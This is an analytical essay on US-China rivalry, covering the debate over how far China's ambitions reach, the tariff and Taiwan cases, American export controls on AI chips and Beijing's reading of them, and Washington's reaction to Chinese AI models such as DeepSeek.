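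In one of four letters to the journal about the article, Gruffydd-Jones (2026, *Correspondence*) welcomed the challenge to conventional opinion but thought this answer did not solve the problem. The data show what China says it wants, but its leaders may not themselves believe what they want their people to believe.

This objection does not refute the claim that teaching a message constrains leaders, because the message could constrain them even if they did not believe it. But the constraint may be weak, because the Party runs the schools and the news and could present almost any expansion abroad as self-defence.

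If peaceful messages constrain leaders, hostile ones should too. The Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* analyses 1,776 People's Daily editorials about America from 2004 to 2023. It identifies three recurring themes: America is a dangerous hegemon, its moral and social values are poor, and it is in decline. The newspaper pressed all three harder from about 2018–19. A Chinese leader who wanted to compromise with Washington would have to explain why to readers who had been told for years that the United States meant them harm.

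### Words that a count can miss

The other three letters came from Doshi, from Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University, and from Andrea Ghiselli of Exeter and Todd Hall of Oxford. The journal printed all four in its Summer 2026 issue, with a reply by Kang, Wong and Chan.

In Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), *Correspondence*, Ghiselli and Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. A clear example is the phrase "some countries" in the May 2025 white paper.

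This problem could make Xi's speeches look friendlier than they are. He probably names the United States most often when he is meeting Americans or talking about a meeting, when he has to be polite. If he tends to leave the name out when he is criticising, the 176 speeches are not a fair sample of what he says about the country. The close reading of 290 speeches should have caught some of the euphemisms. Even if the speeches are more hostile than they look, the hostility could come from fear as easily as from ambition.

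Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. In 2023 Xi used the phrase about East and West in a speech to new members of the Central Committee and told them that Western countries were "increasingly mired in difficulties", according to an article in China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics. Kang, Wong and Chan discuss an internal speech from that year, apparently the same one, and say Xi was praising China's record at home and emphasised that China could not export its model. Their reading may well be right, but one speech to the people who run the country can matter more than hundreds of newspaper articles.

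Even a descriptive phrase can affect foreign policy. The Party theorist Xin Xiangyang writes in *Chinese Modernization and the "Rise of the East and Decline of the West"* that judging this trend correctly will influence how China forms its international strategy. Doshi's model is based on the same assumption.

### Telling a limited power from an ambitious one

If China's leaders did want to displace the United States, they would have good reason to deny it, because announcing it would unite other countries against them. A commenter on the Pekingnology post pointed out that rising powers have rarely declared such aims. Imperial Japan, for instance, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would counter Western imperialism. The commenter suspected that China's official language would look very similar whether or not the country had hegemonic ambitions. If so, official denials, however numerous,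 do little to show whether it has them.

Closer reading does not settle the dispute, because Xi's proposals are general enough to support different inferences about China's aims. *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (2018) examined his idea of a "community of common destiny", which covers politics, security, development, culture and the environment. It inferred that China sought global leadership and that partnerships centred on China would replace American alliances. Kang, Wong and Chan stressed the promise in a later proposal, the Global Governance Initiative of September 2025, to preserve the international system based on the United Nations.

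Some mistakes in reading Chinese texts are easier to settle than others. In an article for CSIS, Alastair Iain Johnston examined a November 2020 State Department study that drew conclusions about China's long-term intentions. He found that it relied partly on a problematic translation of a speech by Xi and took key phrases out of context.

Internal orders and budgets would reveal more than speeches do, because officials have to act on them. A government seeking a larger role would eventually have to tell its ministries to prepare for it, but outsiders seldom see such documents. China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* sorts Chinese sources by authority, much as Doshi does, but accepts that public texts cannot settle how a belief in American decline affects Beijing's policy.

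Actions are therefore the better test, provided one kind of government would avoid them. Taking over from the United States would be expensive, since China would have to protect distant partners and pay for much of what the United States pays for now. A 2026 article in China Leadership Monitor leaves open whether China is willing to bear such costs, and says that rhetoric without economic resources behind it expresses an ambition but is not a plan. The article also describes an aim that fits neither label well, arguing that Beijing wants to revise the political foundations of the American-led order while keeping the parts of the wider system that benefit China.

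China's behavior when it thinks the United States is weak should also help reveal its aims, since an ambitious power would be expected to push harder. The article on Xi's 2023 speech found that belief in American decline had not made Chinese policy more aggressive. Until recently, officials seemed to think that time was on their side and that they should avoid provoking a country that could still lash out. This caution fits limited aims somewhat better than expansive ones, although a patient rival would also wait.

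New territorial claims would count heavily against Kang, Wong and Chan, and a settlement of the disputed maritime borders would count in their favour. Ghiselli (2026) raises a harder case, arguing that even if China's goals are unchanged, it now acts faster and takes more risks in pursuing them, as its clashes with neighbours show. His argument weakens the conclusion that the military threat is small, since a war over Taiwan would upset the entire region, but it does not refute the claim that China has few aims.

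China's weapons are limited evidence of its aims. Erickson (2025) notes that the Pentagon's latest report on China's military lists a conventional missile, the DF-27, that can reach part of the American homeland. The report also puts China's nuclear warheads in the low 600s as of 2024. A government seeking world leadership would want both, but so would one that cared only about Taiwan and expected to have to keep the United States out of a war there.

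In *The Defensive Aggressor*, Zenobia Chan (2026) argues that China's goals have hardly changed since 1949, but that its ways of defending them look expansionist from outside. One example is its drive for self-reliance in technology, including AI. Chinese leaders regard this as insurance against foreign pressure, while Washington often sees it as a challenge to American leadership. Another example came after American pressure led to the removal of the Hong Kong company that ran two ports at the Panama Canal. Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the shipping groups that temporarily took over. The Chinese government saw the summons as a way to protect trade routes, but to others it looked like coercion.

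### Fear for the regime

Scobell and He also think Beijing looks mostly inward, but they mainly criticize how Americans reason about China. They argue that American analysts measure what China can do and then assume it intends the worst. They trace the habit partly to "net assessment", a Pentagon method of comparing rival forces that gives most weight to what analysts can measure. Chinese leaders make the same mistake when they infer hostile intentions from America's armed forces, alliances and cultural influence.

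Scobell and He think that fear for the regime's survival drives Beijing. In their account, Party leaders feel fairly secure in the short term but worry about the longer term, which is one reason they produce so many multi-year plans. Scobell and He also describe Beijing as reactive, usually responding to what it sees as American provocations. They apply the argument to tariffs and Taiwan, but neither case supports it as well as they suggest.

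### The tariff case

When Trump raised tariffs on China in April 2025, his administration expected the economic pain to make Beijing give in. China instead imposed its own tariffs and restricted rare earth exports. Talks followed in Geneva, London and Stockholm, and then the truce in Busan.

Scobell and He attribute the retaliation to the Party's need for legitimacy. Its leaders take credit for prosperity and fear public anger when growth falters, so they had a reason to settle. But the Chinese public already saw the United States as a threat, and a quick surrender would have made the leaders look weak, so they chose to fight despite the cost.

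This is plausible, but Scobell and He also give a simpler explanation. Beijing had expected another trade war since Trump's first term and had prepared for it. It calculated that the tariffs would hurt the American economy at least as much as China's and that Washington would eventually back down. A government with that much leverage had reason to retaliate whether it was ambitious or afraid of its own people.

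The case also doesn't fit well with their complaint that Americans focus too much on capabilities, since by their own account Washington underestimated China's capabilities as well as its resolve. If the administration had looked more closely at rare earths, it would have had warning without any theory of what Party leaders feared.

A different kind of evidence could show whether leaders were driven mainly by fear of looking weak or relied on leverage. Fear should have made them resist hardest in public and concede more in private. If they relied on leverage, the size of their concessions should have depended on the strength of their economic position, regardless of the audience.

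### The Taiwan case

Many American assessments treat China's military build-up as preparation for an invasion of Taiwan, often with 2027 as the date. Scobell and He think these assessments mistake the ability to invade for a plan to do so. Beijing has long preferred what it calls "peaceful reunification", which involves sustained pressure short of war, including harassment at sea, flights near the island and economic punishment, with occasional rewards. It aims to wear down Taiwan's will to resist, and invasion is its least preferred option.

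They infer that China's choice between pressure and war depends on whether its leaders think pressure is working. American promises to defend Taiwan, and larger arms sales, might persuade those leaders that pressure has failed. Scobell and He recommend reassurance alongside threats. Their model is President George W. Bush's conduct in 2003, when he stood beside the Chinese premier and publicly rebuked Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, for trying to change the status quo. Kang, Wong and Chan also recommend a return to Bush's approach.

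There is good evidence that Beijing would rather not fight. But nearly every government, even an ambitious one, would rather win without a war, so this preference is evidence about China's methods, not the extent of its aims. The 2003 example is also old. China was much weaker then and could not have counted on taking Taiwan by force, so it is hard to know how much of the calm to credit to Bush.

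China's restraint since then has other possible explanations, including that Xi wanted to invade but doubted his generals. Scobell and He note that Xi does not seem fully confident in his armed forces and has kept purging their commanders, including Zhang Youxia, one of the most senior, in January 2026. In an earlier briefing, the US Department of Defense said that such purges might have disrupted the military's progress towards its 2027 goals.

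Kang, Wong and Chan said in an East Asia Forum article, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, that Taiwan was not the first in a list of targets. Scobell and He are less sure that China would stop at Taiwan. They consider a successful seizure of the island unlikely in the near future, but think that gaining it could lead Beijing to reconsider its aims. They think Beijing would most likely redouble its efforts to dominate the South and East China Seas, and might then try to turn the western Pacific into a Chinese sphere of influence. Their case for reassurance therefore carries a risk they do not resolve, because they want Washington to help convince Chinese leaders that unification is on course, yet think unification is the event most likely to enlarge China's ambitions.

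## American controls on AI chips and how Beijing reads them

American controls on AI chips are a good test of China's accusation that the United States is trying to contain it, because they are meant to hold China back in at least one technology.

Three weeks before the first broad controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new aim for American policy (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, which do a computer's calculations and hold its data.

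A country that wants to stay two generations ahead can let its rival improve as long as it improves just as fast, but a country that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to slow its rival down. Sullivan also praised that year's technology restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced the Russians to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and he recommended export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries. A Chinese official who already suspected containment could reasonably take these remarks as a warning.

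But Sullivan spent more of the speech on domestic investment, foreign scientists and allies than on restrictions. Congress had not yet appropriated the research money he wanted, so he had a reason to make the contest sound urgent. He also spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". If he believed that, he may have wanted the larger lead mainly to keep the United States from being overtaken.

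### The controls of October 2022

The Commerce Department issued the controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explains that sellers needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for its more advanced chip factories. Americans also needed one to help such factories in person. The bureau, which runs American export controls, said China used these technologies to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, develop autonomous weapons and monitor its own citizens.

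The rule restricted an AI chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both, at 4,992 and exactly 600. About a month later Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which was legal because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, though it calculated just as fast.

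China's foreign ministry said that the United States was abusing export controls to keep its technological hegemony, and Xi complained about containment five months later. Some details of the rule support Beijing's reading. The factory limits covered flash memory with 128 or more layers, which goes into phones and laptops as well as military computers. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, but it would consider foreign-owned factories in China case by case, even if they made the same chips.

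Officials worried only about weapons might still have written the rule this way. They could not tell which chips would reach the army, and they may have thought the Chinese government could direct a Chinese-owned factory more easily than a Korean one. A control broad enough to be hard to evade will also hurt many companies that have nothing to do with the military. The rule's breadth is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the aim was containment.

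### A yard that kept growing

In April 2023 Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard and high fence", meaning that the United States would tightly restrict a few technologies with clear military importance and leave ordinary trade alone. He rejected Beijing's description of the policy as a technology blockade.

The controls expanded, although the description of them as a small yard implied that they would stay narrow. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for data exchange, which brought the A800 and its successor under control. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI chips, along with more factory equipment and about 140 companies. China responded with the ban on mineral sales that it later suspended under the truce. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced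 chips almost everywhere in the world.

Chinese officials and commentators took the repeated widening of the controls as proof that the security argument was an excuse. In May 2026, the Party's main journal said the controls had gone beyond targeted restrictions to become a "systematic ecosystem blockade", according to The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*. Telecoms analyst Ma Jihua complained in the Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that Washington could redefine any normal commercial channel as a "security loophole".

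Some of the widening has a more ordinary explanation. When a rule sets a fixed threshold, chip designers can make a product that falls just below it, and the government has to revise the rule or accept that it no longer works. The 2023 revision responded to one such product, the A800, which gave Chinese companies most of what the first rule was supposed to deny them. The controls on memory and factory equipment are different because they made it harder for China to produce its own chips. They fit Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead much better than the idea of a small yard.

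### The H20 and the fear of dependence

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It calculated far more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but it had plenty of fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025, during the tariff war, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. Three months later, the company said that the government had promised to grant the licences.

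Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC. He said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, but not its best chips, or even its third best. He also connected the decision to a deal for China to resume exporting rare earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

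Chinese officials had objected to the ban, but they did not welcome the sale either. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone track the chips or shut them down remotely. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted some of China's senior leaders.

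Chinese officials objected to both the ban and the sale, and the two objections were consistent. A ban hurts Chinese companies immediately, but if they rely on American chips, a later ban will hurt them more. The Trump administration had just shown it could stop sales almost overnight, and Lutnick had said that the purpose of allowing them was to create dependence.

Each government's conduct has more than one explanation. The link to magnets and the share of revenue suggest that the White House was using the H20 to bargain, and it might have traded the chip away regardless of what it thought about China's rise. The Chinese regulator may have feared sabotage, but it also had a reason to discourage sales of the H20 because Huawei was trying to sell its own AI chips to Chinese companies.

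### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

In December 2025, after meeting Xi in Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper family, two generations behind the company's best chips. Nvidia had also asked to sell the Blackwell chips in between, but the administration never approved them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

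Under the rule that followed in January, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing almost all of them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. The company's sales to China could not exceed half its sales to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

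This was a more polite version of Lutnick's argument. Trump also had a truce with Xi to protect and tariff revenue to gain, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him persistently. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Officials carrying out a plan to hold back Chinese AI would not normally hurry to supply it with chips, unless they really believed in the dependence theory.

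China then became the main obstacle. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in August. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 under its American licence, but had to keep most outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

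On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. It had sold China $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter.

Those sales show how much Chinese companies wanted the chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes Beijing restricting imports to reduce dependence on the United States just as Chinese companies needed more computing power. A company trying to release a model this year has different priorities from an official planning the chip industry of 2035, and people who refer to "the Chinese view" of American chips usually mean the official's view.

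Beijing let in a few thousand H200s at a time, which suggests that officials wanted to keep China's leading AI companies going while leaving most of the market to Huawei. If they had been convinced that the chip contained a hidden switch, they would probably have kept it out of those companies altogether.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained chips that the United States never agreed to sell them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end is fairly well supported.

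*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China, including chips bought by universities and chips shipped through Southeast Asia. Trade figures show a similar pattern. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). In December 2025 an American officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had already sent the servers to China and showed the officer dummies carrying stickers from the real machines.

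American officials often say that "China" smuggles chips. The chips are worth much more in China than elsewhere, so private traders would smuggle them even if the Chinese government took no interest. Purchases by state universities are better evidence of official tolerance, though a university may simply want computers for its researchers.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without breaking any American rule. The Commerce Department used to say that providing computing power was a service, not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware or software. An Alibaba engineer in Hangzhou could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that Alibaba could not legally import into China.

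On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration restricted Chinese-owned companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official name for AI, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a certain amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the same product of speed and bits that the government used in 2022. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model.

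The rule also applies to chips already installed. Data centres have 90 days to get a licence or drop the Chinese customers who exceed the limit. Suppliers now need a licence to send any advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for some American buyers. The administration also formally abolished Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

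### How Beijing read the November rule

The new rule appeared three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and accused the United States of interfering in China's normal trade with other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

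Some Chinese experts described divisions within the American government. Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the policy technological containment, but told the Global Times that officials had issued the rule hastily because of "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles". Chen also thought the exception for American companies showed that Washington wanted a commercial advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that different American agencies had "different practices" and that Beijing would be patient while Washington decided.

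Good evidence supports the domestic explanation. The Commerce Department said in its own announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Huang had resigned four days earlier after reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who, American officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and critics in Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of letting chips reach China.

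Scandal may therefore explain the rule's timing better than strategy does, but its content reflects strategy. Specialists had been asking for such a rule for about a year, and it follows directly from the aim of keeping the best chips from China. The rule exempts chips used for social media and other commercial purposes, which suggests that Washington isn't trying to slow the whole Chinese economy. In practice the exemption may not help much, because Alibaba and ByteDance build advanced AI models as well as running shopping and video apps. How the Commerce Department treats their applications will be better evidence of American aims than the text of the rule.

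Beijing did not carry out its threat. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, and soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University as saying China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce but still had a "re-escalation switch". By then Trump had helped Huang get his job back after only eleven days. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing saw this as a huge victory because it showed that the president still believed in selling technology to China.

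Chinese leaders' patience suggests that they distinguish between Trump and his officials, at least when deciding what to do. If they thought every American restriction came from one settled plan, they would have had little reason to wait. Their patience could also reflect Xi's wish for a quiet year before the Party congress of 2027.

### Congress

Many members of Congress want stricter limits written into law so that a president can't trade them away. One bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block individual chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Beijing protested against the MATCH Act, and Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, called Trump's May visit a crucial chance for China to get it stopped, according to The Business Times.

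The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to verify their location. Its supporters want to catch smugglers, but the Chinese regulator raised this same feature with Nvidia in 2025. Requiring it openly by law would do little to reassure a Chinese official who worries about hidden access.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over rented computing. WilmerHale points out that the department had asked for this law, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then issued the November rule without it. Companies that challenge the rule in court may cite that request against the government.

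Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, but the incoming Democratic majority is unlikely to be more lenient. In the first week of December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified privately to two House committees and publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, said Huang had admitted that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). At the Senate hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)).

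### What the controls have done to China's supply

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but still a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Before the November rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of it from American-designed chips. It also estimated that the United States had about sixteen times as much computing power for training AI as China.

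The institute estimated that Chinese companies rented about 24 per cent of their computing power abroad in 2026 and got another 22 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If these figures are right, nearly half of their computing power came through routes the American government is now trying to close. Rented chips matter even more for the most advanced work because they are in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts them at about a fifth of China's total computing power but a third of what it can use to train its best models.

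All these numbers are rough. In April ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders don't know how much compute Chinese companies rent or smuggle.

Shipment figures make China look closer to self-reliance in AI chips than it is. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia had 34 per cent of the market and Huawei 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But IDC counts every chip equally, and a Huawei chip has much less computing power than one of Nvidia's best. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to provide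 less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

That share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. China also cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. Limits on memory and machines therefore seem to restrict Chinese production more than the better-known limits on finished chips, which people can smuggle.

In the months before May 2026, many Chinese AI services rationed access because they did not have enough computing power. The shortage has had less effect on the quality of Chinese models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the best ones are only about six and a half months behind their American counterparts, and attributes the small gap partly to distillation.

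### The American argument over whether to sell

American supporters of the controls mostly argue that the rules prolong the American lead in AI. Feith, a former Trump administration official, says that scale matters increasingly in frontier AI, so a company with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks they could be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule alone could add six months to the American lead if the government enforces it.

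A six-month gain, though modest in most industries, matters more to people who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. A small lead might then grow quickly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats this possibility as central to the debate over controls. People will accept a good deal of Chinese anger in exchange for six months if they think such a process is near and dangerous in the wrong hands, but not if they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did.

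Huang and other critics argue that the controls strengthen the companies they are supposed to weaken. They say a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, giving Huawei more money and more customers to learn from. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites a Cold War precedent, in which Western controls delayed the other side's technological advances but did not prevent them. Chinese developers have also adapted. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's AI industry was concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and robots, partly because it lacked computing power.

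The controls may also make the two governments more hostile toward each other. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to see even defensive measures as offensive. If American officials restrict chips because they fear Chinese weapons, and Chinese officials respond by building an industry that Americans then fear, the result is a security dilemma.

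Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that selling chips to China would slow its drive for self-reliance. He wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that sales would give it a big boost in the meantime (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Both Amodei and Huang have money at stake, since Nvidia, which Huang runs, wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

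The history supports Amodei's view of China's intentions, since Beijing set up a large state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. But the controls changed what Chinese companies wanted. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei, whatever the government preferred, but now they have to plan for a time when they can't buy anything else.

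Huang's case is also stronger for finished chips than for the equipment that makes them. Selling an H200 takes a customer from Huawei, at least for a while, but selling advanced machines to a Chinese factory would help it supply Huawei. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, stressed the controls on equipment when he told senators in June that the American lead "has to be sustained". An American government could sell more chips and fewer machines without contradicting itself, although Chinese officials would probably see that as the dependence Lutnick had described.

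A more basic problem with the strategy of dependence is that it needs China's cooperation. The United States offered to sell the H200, but Beijing left most of the chips in a Hong Kong warehouse.

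## Chinese AI models and how Washington reads them

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that few people in Washington had heard of, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, more than two years after the American chip controls took effect. R1 was a reasoning model, which meant it worked through a problem in writing before answering. It had open weights and came close to o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, because investors doubted that good AI would keep needing so many of its chips.

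### How Washington received DeepSeek

Much of the shock was about cost. DeepSeek said that training V3, the base model for R1, had cost about $5.6 million, far less than American companies were spending. It stated in its technical report that this figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of the whole project.

R1 was awkward for officials who had expected the controls to keep Chinese companies well behind. Either DeepSeek had found ways to do more with fewer chips, or it had taken something from American companies. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

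That April, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report. The committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and altered its answers to suit Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. It considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. DeepSeek also appeared to use Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States did not allow into China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called DeepSeek a reflection of the Party's "broader strategy to undermine U.S. national security and technological leadership", according to the South Asian Herald (2025).

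All four findings could be true of a private company that had no part in such a strategy. Every company that runs a chatbot in China has to censor it, and ambitious companies everywhere buy the best chips they can get and copy their competitors. The finding about data concerns DeepSeek's own app and website, and an American who downloads the weights can run R1 without sending anything to China.

Chinese leaders quickly embraced DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and another with Xi Jinping a month later. The meetings show that the government wanted to be associated with DeepSeek's success, but not that it had planned or paid for it.

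### The company's account, and why it gave the weights away

DeepSeek describes itself as a research company that grew out of Liang's hedge fund and had to economise on chips. Its researchers told the referees of a paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some text written by other companies' AI. Outsiders cannot easily check this account, because DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data.

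Liang had explained the open releases in his 2024 interview. He thought that secrecy would protect a company's lead only briefly and that the company's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. He also thought that DeepSeek lost little by publishing and that engineers liked to see others build on their work.

A company that is behind has other commercial reasons to release its weights. Foreign customers who won't send their data to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on their own machines. Releasing the weights also lets a developer that is short of chips rely on other companies for the computing power to run its model. The strategy has won users in the United States. O'Brien reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the popular coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had built its latest product on a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

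Beijing has its own reasons to approve of companies publishing their models' weights. In *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (2026), Yilun Zhang writes that the Chinese government wants AI to serve industrial upgrading and economic growth, and contrasts this with an American approach based on security. Zhang is at the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank set up with money from a Chinese foundation. On Zhang's account, cheap and open models suit China's development plans. They could also give China influence abroad. A company looking for customers and a government looking for influence would both want the weights published, so publication is little evidence of which of them is in charge.

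### How far behind Chinese models are

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably about half a year behind the best American ones. The Institute for Progress estimated the gap at six and a half months, near the middle of the range of estimates. The US Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. DeepSeek wrote in its V4 report that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months, Lawfare noted. This is good evidence that a gap existed, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

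Others see almost no gap. In spring 2026, researchers at Stanford University wrote that the performance gap had "effectively closed". Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said in August that Chinese companies might start to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. His company distributes open-weight models, so he benefits when people take them seriously.

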